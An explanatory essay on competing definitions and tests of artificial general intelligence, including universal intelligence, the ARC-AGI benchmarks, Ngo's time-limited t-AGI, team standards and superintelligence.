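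Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern and "strange" if they don't. They expect AI to be strange, with even very capable systems sometimes making mistakes that hardly any person would make. A person who thought a dropped glass would float would probably be badly confused about many other things, but the same mistake from an AI might be isolated. They conclude that neither a few silly errors nor an excellent IQ score settles whether a system has general intelligence.

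People who use these tests can accept much of this criticism. A consumer price index also depends on somebody's choice of goods and weights, yet it is useful for comparing one year with the next. Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are measuring human-level AI, so the human standard is part of what they set out to measure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't think all comparisons are arbitrary, since they agree that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

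A tester can also avoid weights by requiring a system to match the comparison human on every ability in the list. The Hendrycks pass mark of 100% does this, as would a rule requiring a system to score above the median on all ten of Google DeepMind's faculties. Model X and Model Y would then both have to count such a system as matching a human, as long as they used the same list.

This makes the definition clearer, but a strange intelligence might never meet it. A system could diagnose diseases better than any doctor, run a company and learn a new language in an afternoon, and still score 99% because it couldn't hum along to a tune. It would not be an AGI under the Hendrycks definition, though Chilson and Schwitzgebel would say that its general intelligence might be outstanding.

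## Is the ability to learn new things the real criterion?

Most of the tests described so far measure what a system can do when it is tested and ignore what it could learn to do later. Some researchers think this is the wrong thing to measure. In their view, a person who speaks no Korean but could learn it in a year is more intelligent than a phrasebook, which contains thousands of Korean sentences but can't learn. They therefore think a definition of AGI should compare how well machines and people learn.

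Pei Wang holds a similar view. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) quotes his definition of intelligence as the capacity "to adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system has limited memory, has to respond in time, and can't know what will come up next. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) adds that one system is more general than another if it can adapt to a wider range of environments within realistic limits.

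### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "AGI" to Goertzel, later tried to turn the idea of succeeding in many environments into mathematics. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define the intelligence of any system with one formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, which can be anything that receives information and chooses actions, such as a program or a person |
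| μ | An environment, such as a game, with rules that determine what the agent observes and what reward it gets |
| E | All the environments whose rules a computer could follow and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment |
| K(μ) | The environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
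| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

One environment in *Universal Intelligence* is a game in which someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. The best strategy is always to guess one if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, an agent that notices can score higher by changing its guess. The formula contains no term for learning, but no agent can do well across all the environments without learning, because it doesn't know in advance which environment it is in.

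The term 2^(−K(μ)) sets the weight of each environment, and each additional bit of complexity halves that weight. Legg and Hutter base this on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next one. An agent that expects simple patterns should do better on average, so simple environments get more weight.

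Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 5 and 20 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/32 and about one in a million. A specialist that earned the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing in the others would score about 0.000001. A generalist that earned half the reward in each of the two simpler ones would score 0.14. For the same reason, Deep Blue has a very low universal intelligence, lower than that of a crude program that records which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats them.

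This gives a fixed rule for the weights, which *A Definition of AGI* had to choose by judgment, but the rule is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the focus on decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. K also depends on the programming language used to describe the environments. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to K, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for any reasonable choice. But even ten extra bits would cut an environment's weight by a factor of about 1,000.

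Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method can find K. It is often easy to find a short program that describes an environment, but proving that no shorter one exists requires knowing what every shorter program eventually outputs. Some of those programs run forever, and no method can always tell which ones. A tester would also need to try an infinite number of environments. Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* because the measure is "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can get ever closer to the true value but never finish.

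Legg and Hutter reply that they were offering a definition, not a test. They compare it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is useful even though no finite set of checks can prove that a sequence is random. That is a fair defense, but the formula also lacks a pass mark for AGI. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score, and suspect the score might not be very high, because much of the brain specializes in processing information from the human senses. A theoretical agent called AIXI would get the highest possible score. It considers every possible environment and every possible future before each move, with unlimited time to think, which makes it nearly the opposite of what Wang meant by intelligence.

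### Skill relative to experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its experience, its built-in knowledge and how far the tasks differ from those it has met before. He calls skill itself "merely the output of the process of intelligence". *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses this definition as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure required.

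For example, suppose an Italian speaker and a Japanese speaker reach the same level of Spanish after 100 hours of lessons. The Japanese speaker started with much less relevant knowledge, so by Chollet's definition they showed more intelligence on this task. A program trained on a billion Spanish sentences might speak better than either and still rank as the least intelligent of the three.

Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet thinks that general AI should be compared with humans and start from similar basic knowledge. His formal version uses the same branch of mathematics as K, so it is no easier to calculate exactly. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. A judge near retirement may learn little in a year, but writing a good judgment still takes intelligence.

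Chollet's practical test was a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. The test taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, and solving it requires only basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

These puzzles were hard for AI for about five years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly until 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length before answering. In 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2, a second set of puzzles that take people about five minutes. By November 2026, ARC Prize's results list showed GPT-6.2 scoring 98.5% on the first set and 95.8% on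 the second.

The foundation doesn't take those scores at face value. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test in which the foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle as a grid of numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or saying which color each number stood for. In its reasoning, the model still correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta. The foundation concludes that ARC-AGI data was well represented in the model's training. It also believes that companies, deliberately or not, have trained models on enormous numbers of similar puzzles. A model can invent puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the successful ones, millions of times over. In Chollet's terms, this training increases the experience behind the score, so the same score indicates less intelligence.

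### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells, and the player can use at most a few keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what winning involves. In one game, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols, and find out by experimenting what the colored shapes do. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and each has several levels that build on earlier ones.

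ARC Prize paid nearly 500 members of the public to try candidate games at a test center in San Francisco. It reports that humans can solve 100% of the games it kept. This means at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished every level, so a typical person wouldn't necessarily finish them all.

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it and takes someone near the middle as the baseline. It divides that person's number of actions by the model's and squares the result. If the person needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model gets 25% for the level. If the model needs 50, it gets 4%, and the official test stops it there. Later levels count for more, so a model that matched the baseline on the first three of five levels and then got stuck would score 40% for the game.

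When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize first compared models with the second-best of the ten people, then switched to the baseline nearer the middle. In the revised paper, Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest score of the March models, at 0.50%. A later model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The results list shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5, both in July.

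In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This is the best figure to compare with the 0.50%, because both tests gave the model little help beyond letting it carry notes from one turn to the next. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's memory features. The results list now also includes scores of up to 100%, for GPT-6.2, but it doesn't specify the harness, so these scores can't be compared with the 62.7%.

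ARC Prize had expected even models that could finish the games to need many more actions than people. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It also invented a compact notation for its notes, recording where each object was and which moves had to come next. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as people.

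### What the score leaves out

The score counts only actions in the game, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without affecting its score. This makes sense as a measure of how much experience the model needs, but the comparison with humans is very different when other resources, such as money, are counted. Astra's 62.7% run cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game, plus $5 for each one they solved. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and Astra was far less cost-efficient than the human players.

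A company could also train a model for these games, as seems to have happened with the earlier puzzles. ARC Prize keeps 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately made them different from the public ones. Its early experiments suggest that narrow preparation doesn't transfer well. A harness that Duke University researchers built around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one other game but left it at 0% on another.

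A model is unlikely to succeed at ARC-AGI-3 by memorizing solutions, but a company might still train one on thousands of invented games of the same general kind. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the system impressive but complains that outsiders know little about how it works. Chollet's definition requires a tester to account for all of a system's earlier experience, but ARC-AGI-3 measures only the experience a model gains during a game, not in training. Human players also bring decades of experience, some of it with video games, so the comparison is imperfect on both sides.

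ARC Prize said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and repeated this when Astra's results came out. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Chollet did say in April, according to Semafor, that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI. But the games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, while someone who starts a business has to decide what would count as success, and the market may change before they achieve it. Marcus expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks like this.

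### A degree, a discovery and an artificial scientist

Other proposals test learning on a larger scale. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concludes that no generally accepted test for AGI exists and lists the *robot student test* among the older proposals. In this test, usually credited to Goertzel, a robot enrolls at a university, takes the same classes as human students and earns a degree.

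The test is a better measure of learning if the robot doesn't already know the material. A language model may have read the textbook and thousands of old exam papers in training, so it could pass the final exam without learning anything from the course. To avoid this, the university could teach a newly invented language or recent research that the model has never seen. Several years of seminars and group projects would also test much more than a 20-minute game does. But many adults never earn a degree, so a machine that failed might still learn as well as a typical person.

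Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a much harder test at the AI Impact Summit in 2026. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* quotes him as suggesting "training an AI system with a knowledge cut off at 1911". The tester would then see whether the system could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. If it could, Hassabis said, "it’s AGI".

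An advantage of this *Einstein test* is that the system can't have read the answer, as long as its training data contains no later text. Later text is hard to exclude, because a scanned book from 1900 may have an introduction from 1960. There is also much less text from before 1911 than companies use to train models today, so a system might fail only because it had too little to learn from. The tester's prompt could also give away most of the answer if it asked for a theory in which gravity curves space, whereas Einstein chose the problem himself.

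Nearly every human would fail to rediscover general relativity, so passing this test can't be a necessary condition for AGI, at least if the comparison is with a typical adult. But Hassabis describes it as a sufficient condition, and he defines AGI as a system with "all the cognitive abilities humans can" exhibit, which includes Einstein's. Even so, machines may be able to master physics without general intelligence, as they did chess, so a tester would still have to check whether a machine that passed could also run a hotel.

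Researchers can also test for discovery without going back to 1911, by giving a system unsolved problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations for how fluids move. AGI Society notes that the proof still needed independent scrutiny and that an unreleased model produced it, so it isn't evidence of what Astra can discover. Mathematics is also unusual because others can check a proof step by step. A physicist or biologist has to decide which experiment is worth the money and may wait months for the result.

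In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) compares several accounts of intelligence, chooses adaptation, and defines an AGI as an *artificial scientist*. A scientist has to form hypotheses, test them and change course when they fail, and ARC-AGI-3 requires roughly the same on a small scale. Real scientists never have unlimited data or energy, so a fair test would limit both. Such limits could matter a lot, because current systems use far more energy than people. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to power a human player's brain would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

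### Can a fast learner do the job?

A system could learn very efficiently and still be unable to do most jobs, just as a bright 18-year-old may be able to become a surgeon but isn't ready to operate. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3. AGI Society lists OpenAI's own results for the model, which include 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, but only 41.4% on the work benchmark AutomationBench.

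Someone who defines AGI by learning can reply that the 18-year-old is already generally intelligent and only needs training. If so, the fair test of a machine is to train it for the job as one would train a person, then see how well it does. Ng's call center test includes a short version of this training. Surgery takes years to learn, though, and a trainee surgeon has to remember what went wrong the day before.

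Current systems are weakest at learning new things. Developers normally stop changing a language model's internal settings before they release it, so it doesn't learn from its work the way an employee does. It can use the current conversation and any notes that its harness saves. *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new long-term memories. People who say that newer models can learn on the job usually mean that the models keep good notes.

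Notes can help a lot. In the simulated humanoid test, the best model completed most of its attempts with only its own notes and code from practice. When ARC Prize gave Astra a harness that let it run its own code, Astra wrote a program to solve the maze game, then added rules for combat and moving patrols. Someone could save a program like this and reuse it months later. Some skills are harder to write down, such as telling that a customer is about to complain or knowing how hard to pull on a stitch.

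ARC-AGI-3 does not test whether learning lasts, because in the standard harness a model's notes carry over between levels of a game but not between games. ARC Prize could test this by letting a model keep its notes through a long series of games and checking whether it needs fewer actions in the later ones. ARC Prize could then repeat the first game a month later to check whether the model still knows how to play.

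## Must an AGI match one person, an expert or a whole team?

ARC-AGI-3 compares a machine with human players who were members of the public, while the Einstein test compares it with one of the greatest physicists in history. A machine could match those players and still fall far short of Einstein. Some definitions go further and compare a machine with a company or a country.

### From a typical adult to a whole economy

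The definitions can be ordered by the person or group that a system has to match. Law is a convenient example, because almost any adult can do some legal tasks, while other legal tasks need a large firm.

| Comparison human | A legal task at that level |
|---|---|
| A typical adult | Find the rent and the notice period in a lease |
| An expert | Notice that a clause in the lease is unenforceable |
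| The best human in the field | Think of an argument that changes how courts read such clauses |
| A team | Handle the purchase of a company with 300 leases in four countries |
| An economy | Do the work of every law firm and court, and everyone else's work too |

Some definitions are hard to place in this table. jasmi.news quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". If "a typical human" means any ordinary person, the definition belongs in the first row. But an ordinary person can't land an airliner or remove an appendix, so a machine could meet that standard without being able to do either. If Bostrom means a typical pilot and a typical surgeon, the machine has to match a different trained person in each profession, which is much harder.

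*A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated adult as its standard, and Ng's call center test in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* uses a skilled professional. On Google DeepMind's scale, a "competent" system must match the median skilled adult, and a system at the top level outperforms everyone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described AGI as working "at human level, in many fields", but that description doesn't specify which human.

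*Transformative AI*, at the other end, means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky used the term while running Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. According to jasmi.news, he deliberately allowed for systems that lack many human abilities. A system that did nothing except invent cheap sources of energy might qualify, even though it couldn't do most of the work that people do.

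### Nobody is an expert in everything

No one person is as good as an expert in every field. The professionals who wrote the tasks for OpenAI's GDPval test came from 44 occupations and had an average of 14 years' experience. Getting that much experience in each of the 44, one after another, would take 616 years. A system that must perform at expert level in every field therefore needs the knowledge of a large staff, even if the definition describes it as matching "a human".

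This standard doesn't yet cover what a staff can do together. The 44 professionals could each pass a test in their own occupation without ever meeting, but to run a hospital they would also have to agree on a budget. One system with all their knowledge would have an advantage over any staff, though, because it could notice that a change to the lease causes a tax problem without specialists having to consult each other.

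Requiring a system to match the best human in each field is stricter still. Hassabis's definition seems to require this, since it covers every human cognitive ability. A machine that was second best in the world at everything would fail this standard, yet it would be far more capable overall than anyone who beat it.

The same ambiguity affects forecasts. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be "smarter than any single human" by the following year. *2025 in AI predictions* rated this mostly false, but noted that AI's uneven abilities made it difficult to judge. The prediction could mean that AI would beat each person at that person's best subject, in which case a single person who still did better would prove Musk wrong. It could also mean that AI would beat everyone on some overall measure, which Musk would have to choose.

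### Experts with a time limit

A different way to make the comparison precise is to limit how long the human gets. The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed this in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). A system counts as a *t-AGI* if it does better at most cognitive tasks than most experts would if they had time t for each one. There is then no single moment when AI becomes AGI, only systems that qualify for longer and longer times. These are some of Ngo's examples:

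| Time t | Tasks on which the system must beat most experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognizing an object in a picture |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text or video |
| 1 hour | Sitting an exam, diagnosing a patient or giving a legal opinion |
| 1 day | Negotiating a business deal or reviewing a scientific paper |
| 1 month | Founding a startup or becoming proficient in a new field |
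| 1 year | Basically everything |

When Ngo published the idea, he thought existing systems were 1-second AGIs, nearly 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs.

Ngo chose experts because most people have little experience of most tasks. Asking whether a machine codes better than "most humans" makes little sense, for example, when most humans have never written a program. The time limit applies only to the human, so a 1-day AGI may take a week or run many copies of itself. A system could therefore qualify even if it is too slow for a client who needs an answer tomorrow. Ngo expects this to matter little in most cases, because once a system can do a task at all, it will usually need only a tiny share of the world's computing power.

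Time is a useful measure of difficulty if longer tasks are harder in a way that more speed can't fix. Ngo thinks they are, because staying coherent for a long time is very difficult. People still struggle with it, even though evolution presumably favored those who were good at it. Training a machine on month-long tasks also takes more computing power and calendar time than training on short ones, so developers can't collect as many examples. And the longer a language model works on something, the less its situation resembles its training.

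One reader objected that timing experts only while they answer a question leaves out the important work they did beforehand. Edward Witten, a leading string theorist, could answer many questions about string theory in one second, but only because he has spent decades thinking about it. The reader had helped with the early design of an unusual lidar, a device that measures distances with a laser. After a month or two of puzzling over it, he could immediately list the effects of using a weaker laser.

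Ngo replied that the framework covers this if the tester describes the task properly. Designing the lidar is a one-month task, so it takes a 1-month AGI. He considers it unfair to ask only the questions that one expert happens to have been studying, because the machine would also know many things about lidar that the expert doesn't. This is a reasonable defense, but it means that a tester has to decide how much of a person's preparation belongs to the task, so timing the person isn't enough to find t.

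Another commenter pointed out that becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics from scratch takes people longer than a year. A machine that could work in every existing profession but couldn't learn a new one would still leave work for humans as new professions appeared. Ngo had argued that people can almost always split longer projects, such as the proof of Fermat's last theorem, into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole. But finding the right parts can be the hardest step. A thousand competent mathematics students might each prove a small result quickly and never discover which results would together prove the theorem.

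### One lawyer for a day, ten specialists for a year

Ngo extends the idea to teams with the *(t,n)-AGI*, which beats any group of n humans working together on a task for time t. This also raises the standard from beating "most experts" to beating "any group". A 1-day AGI has to beat most lawyers at a one-day legal task, while a (1 day, 1)-AGI has to beat even the best lawyer.

Suppose a bakery asks a lawyer to check a 60-page lease and draft changes by the end of the day. The lawyer has to find the clauses that could hurt the bakery, work out which ones the landlord might give up, and write replacements. Everything the lawyer needs is in the document, in their memory or in a legal database. Another lawyer can read the result that evening and judge it.

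Now suppose a city gives ten specialists a year to plan a tram line. The team has two engineers, a surveyor, a lawyer, an accountant, an environmental scientist, an architect, a traffic forecaster, a public liaison officer and a project manager. At 1,800 working hours each, they have 18,000 hours in total, which is 2,250 times the eight hours the lawyer had in the earlier example. But a machine that could do 2,250 separate one-day tasks might still be unable to plan the tram line.

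First, somebody has to divide the work before anyone knows exactly what it involves. Waiting for a complete survey would delay the engineers by two months, but without one they may design a bridge where there is no solid ground. The manager has to choose, and may have to change the plan in March.

Teams can also lose information in handovers. The surveyor might give the engineers a map but forget to mention that the measurements near the river came from an older survey. A lawyer who checks a lease alone doesn't have to pass information to a colleague, but could still forget something.

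The plans also have to stay consistent. If an engineer moves one stop by 30 meters in June, that may change the land the city has to buy, the cost estimate, the noise report and the map that residents saw in May. Ten people form 45 pairs, and any pair can be working from different versions. The application could fail because two documents are inconsistent, even if each might look excellent to an expert in its field.

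Finally, someone has to manage the people involved. The surveyor may resign, the two engineers may stop speaking to each other, and the shopkeepers on the main street will want to know how long the work will block their doors.

A single system that did all ten jobs could avoid some of these difficulties, since nobody would resign and the engineer wouldn't have to explain the new stop to the lawyer. Ngo compares results, so he doesn't require the machine to organize itself as a human team would. (Whether a group of AI agents can count as one system is a separate problem.) The machine would still have to deal with the shopkeepers and remember in November why it rejected a route in February.

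If a system already has expert knowledge in all ten fields, adding specialists to the comparison may raise the standard less than extending the work by months. Ten people working for a day have an advantage over one person mostly because they know more, and the system already has that knowledge. Longer work is harder in a different way, because a person working for a year has to recover from their own mistakes.

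This test would also be very hard to run. If each specialist costs the city $100,000, one human attempt costs $1 million, and a tester would want to repeat the test on several tram lines. The trial would take a year, by which time the model would be out of date. Two teams also couldn't negotiate with the same shopkeepers, because the first team would already have changed the shopkeepers' opinions.

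### Organizations and countries of geniuses

OpenAI has used a five-level scale to describe its progress, with chatbots at the bottom. The top level, "organizations", means AI that can do the work of a whole organization rather than that of one person.

Organizations vary even more than people do, from a three-person firm that trades shares by computer to a national health service. A machine that can only trade might replace the firm, so reaching the fifth level doesn't guarantee breadth unless the system can do the work of many kinds of organization. OpenAI's charter doesn't require this level. A system could outperform an accountant, a translator and a programmer separately, and so meet much of the charter's definition, without being able to run the company that employs them.

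According to jasmi.news, Dario Amodei, who leads the AI company Anthropic, finds the term "AGI" too "religious" and "sci-fi" and prefers "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering". His best-known description, from a 2024 essay, is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He imagines a system that surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies, which can work separately or together.

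This requires the system to match the best human in each field and to run in enough copies to match a population. The number of copies depends largely on how many chips a company owns, so the same model could be one genius in a small laboratory and a country of geniuses in a large datacenter. Unlike a country's scientists, the copies would all have had the same training, so if one misunderstood an experiment, the others might well misunderstand it in the same way.

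*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet that Marcus and Miles Brundage made in December 2024 on ten specific tasks. Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, expected fast progress, and Marcus did not. If AI systems can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Both accept that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

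They say that four of the tasks suit ordinary adults, two need experts, and four push the limits of the most proficient humans. The list seems to run in that order:

| Comparison human | Tasks |
|---|---|
| An ordinary adult | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write a short biography or obituary without made-up facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
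| An expert | Write a persuasive legal brief without invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
| The most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

To meet the rule of eight, a system must produce work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel in at least one category. Even if it does all six of the easier tasks, it still needs two of the last four, and only one of those, converting proofs, does not refer to a major prize. Probably nobody alive could do eight of the ten. Most adults could not even write the obituaries, which Marcus and Brundage later said must match the length and quality of those in The New York Times.

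The bet still doesn't require teamwork, so its standard is closer to a collection of talented individuals than to an organization. It requires a screenplay, which one person can write, rather than a finished film, which takes hundreds of people to make. Marcus and Brundage also left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. They won't accept ten completely separate systems, but they allow some tailoring for each task, using about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

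At odds of ten to one, the bet makes financial sense for Brundage only if he thinks he has at least a 91% chance of winning. (Both have promised to donate their share, so the result decides only which charities benefit.) Other forecasters have been much less confident in him. At one point, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Forecasts on the same page put the chance of AI reliably answering questions about a novel before 2030 at 99%, and of it converting proofs at 90%. The forecasters evidently expected some of the other tasks to be much harder.

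Searches found no published statement of a "Bosnia test" for AGI, so it has no place in this comparison.

### Is a test that most people fail too strict?

One reader of the bet complained that the tasks about prizewinning books, screenplays and discoveries required more than AGI and came close to "super" intelligence. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* mocks similar standards for machines, sarcastically describing PhD-level mathematics, prizewinning fiction and a fortune made on the stock market as "what it means to be human".

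The complaint has some force, because humans are the only clear example of general intelligence, and a definition that almost all of them fail is probably about something else. Such a definition could also mislead the public. A machine that could do everything on a computer that a typical adult can would matter to anyone who works in an office, but they might ignore it if they read that AGI was still decades away because no machine had written a great novel.

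People who prefer strict definitions can reply that much of the hope and fear about AGI concerns machines that could make scientific discoveries or overpower governments, neither of which a typical adult can do. Ngo also argues that a typical adult is a poor standard for work they have never tried. Most people don't know the rules of chess, but it would be strange to call a machine generally intelligent if it couldn't learn to play a decent game.

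A possible compromise is to compare the machine with a typical adult who has had a month of training for each task. This seems fair for chess and for answering calls, but nobody can become a surgeon in a month. It also has the same problem as MIRI's vocational exams, because a person would need more than 80 years to train for 1,000 tasks and would forget the early ones long before finishing.

Much of the disagreement disappears if passing a strict test counts as sufficient for AGI but not necessary. A machine that writes a Pulitzer-caliber book, wins legal arguments and learns new games in an afternoon has given good evidence of general ability. Failing to write the book doesn't show that a machine lacks general ability, because almost no person could write it either. Marcus and Brundage treat success as evidence of general ability, but their bet doesn't say that a system with six successes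 can't be an AGI.

For similar reasons, *A Definition of AGI* can set its standard at a single adult without denying that companies do things no adult can do alone. A system could score 100% and still plan a tram line badly, as most well-educated adults would. Someone deciding whether to let AI run a company would need the team standard, which isn't necessary for judging whether a machine has a human range of abilities.

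### Where does a team become a superintelligence?

Wikipedia describes a superintelligence as a system "much more generally intelligent than humans", and Bostrom defines it as one that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. People don't always distinguish superintelligence from AGI. The host of a World Economic Forum podcast introduced AGI as AI that is "smarter than humans at just about everything", which is nearly Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

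Ngo uses his formula to set a very high bar for superintelligence. He usually has in mind a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which could outdo all of humanity working together for a year. Nobody could run this comparison, because humanity as a whole has never worked together on anything and no humans would be left to judge the result. But it shows how much room there is above a single team, since a system could beat any million people and still not meet this standard.

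Ngo expects the first systems that qualify as AGI for tasks of a given length to be far better than any human at tasks a hundred times shorter. A working year is about 1,800 hours, so the first 1-year AGI would far surpass people at anything that takes them 18 hours, or a little over two working days. Someone who used it only for short tasks, such as checking leases, might already call it superintelligent.

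Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is about how well a system performs in each domain, while the team standard is partly about how much it can do and how well the parts fit together. A system might do the work of a 500-person insurance company while handling each claim about as well as an ordinary clerk. It would match an organization without surpassing the best human at anything. Another might solve mathematical problems that no one has solved but be unable to manage a project for a month. Matching a larger team wouldn't make the first system a superintelligence, at least not until speed and scale let it do things that no number of clerks could.

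In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Hector Zenil of King's College London defines a superintelligence as a system that is flawless at finding the key features of data and predicting whatever can be predicted. No human organization is flawless, so even a system that outperformed all of them might not qualify. Zenil also says that there are no clear boundaries between AGI and superintelligence, and that some people consider AGI a form of superintelligence. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen similarly accepts that AI can be very powerful but doubts that AGI is well defined, because he thinks strong AI is a continuum with no particular starting point.

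If AGI is a continuum, it may not run neatly from typical adult to expert to team to superintelligence. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, told Wiblin (2026) that a system could become superintelligent inside a data center and still not be ready for most senior jobs. He compares it to a brilliant new graduate. It might be the best applicant for an entry-level job in journalism, finance or politics, but it would have no experience of publishing a controversial story and dealing with the reaction. Ord wouldn't make it chief executive of Apple, because it wouldn't know the company's culture, and nobody there would have had time to learn to trust it.

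Such a system would surpass any human in intelligence, as Ord uses the word, but would fail a test that compared it with people who have 30 years of experience. He guesses that it could take between six months and 20 years to reach a senior level, depending on the job. Simulations might shorten this, and so might pooling the experience of many copies, each working in a different company. But even a million copies would have to wait for some events, such as a recession, before they could learn from them.

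## Can many models and tools working together count as one AGI?

A million copies of a model, each working in a different company and pooling what they learn, could be described as one AI system or as a million. A tester has to decide which before comparing the result with a person or a team. The question already comes up with current systems. According to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra helped formalize and verify the proposed Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI's unreleased model produced. Someone who claims that Astra is an AGI can count only Astra's part of this work, but it seems fair to count what both models can do together if the claim is only that OpenAI has an AGI.

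| What the tester examines | Example | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A bare model | A model answers from what it learned in training | How well it would do with the tools people normally give it |
| A model in a harness | A model keeps notes and runs its own code | How much the software contributed |
| A group of copies | Dozens of copies of Claude work on one program | Whether one copy could have done it with more time |
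| Several companies' systems | An assistant sends each question to whichever company's model is best at it | Which systems belong to the group |

Hardly anyone uses a model on its own. Even an ordinary chat needs software that sends the earlier messages back to the model with each new one. But models from several companies form a system only if something connects them. Putting Gemini's best score on one benchmark beside Claude's best score on another doesn't measure a combined system, because no working system had to choose which model to use.

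### When a tool hides a missing ability

Metaculus requires the general AI that assembles its model car to be a *unified* system. For example, the AI should be able to explain its reasoning on a question it has answered, or identify objects while it builds the car. This requirement is meant to rule out a set of specialized programs "cobbled together" for the tests, much like MIRI's Kludge AI.

This is sensible, since a developer who knows the tests in advance could build a separate program for each. But Metaculus's examples only show that the parts share information, and a system could meet them without being a single model. A language model with access to the robot's camera could describe the assembly while other software moved the arms. People are a bit like this, since a driver can explain why she braked without knowing how her brain controlled her leg.

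*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and others, raises a different concern, *capability contortions*, in which developers use a model's strengths to compensate for a serious weakness and so make the system look more general than it is. For example, a model that can't store new memories can still work on a large program if someone gives it all the code at the start of each session. Its working memory then substitutes for long-term memory. This takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention with text, and doesn't scale to tasks that build up context over days or weeks.

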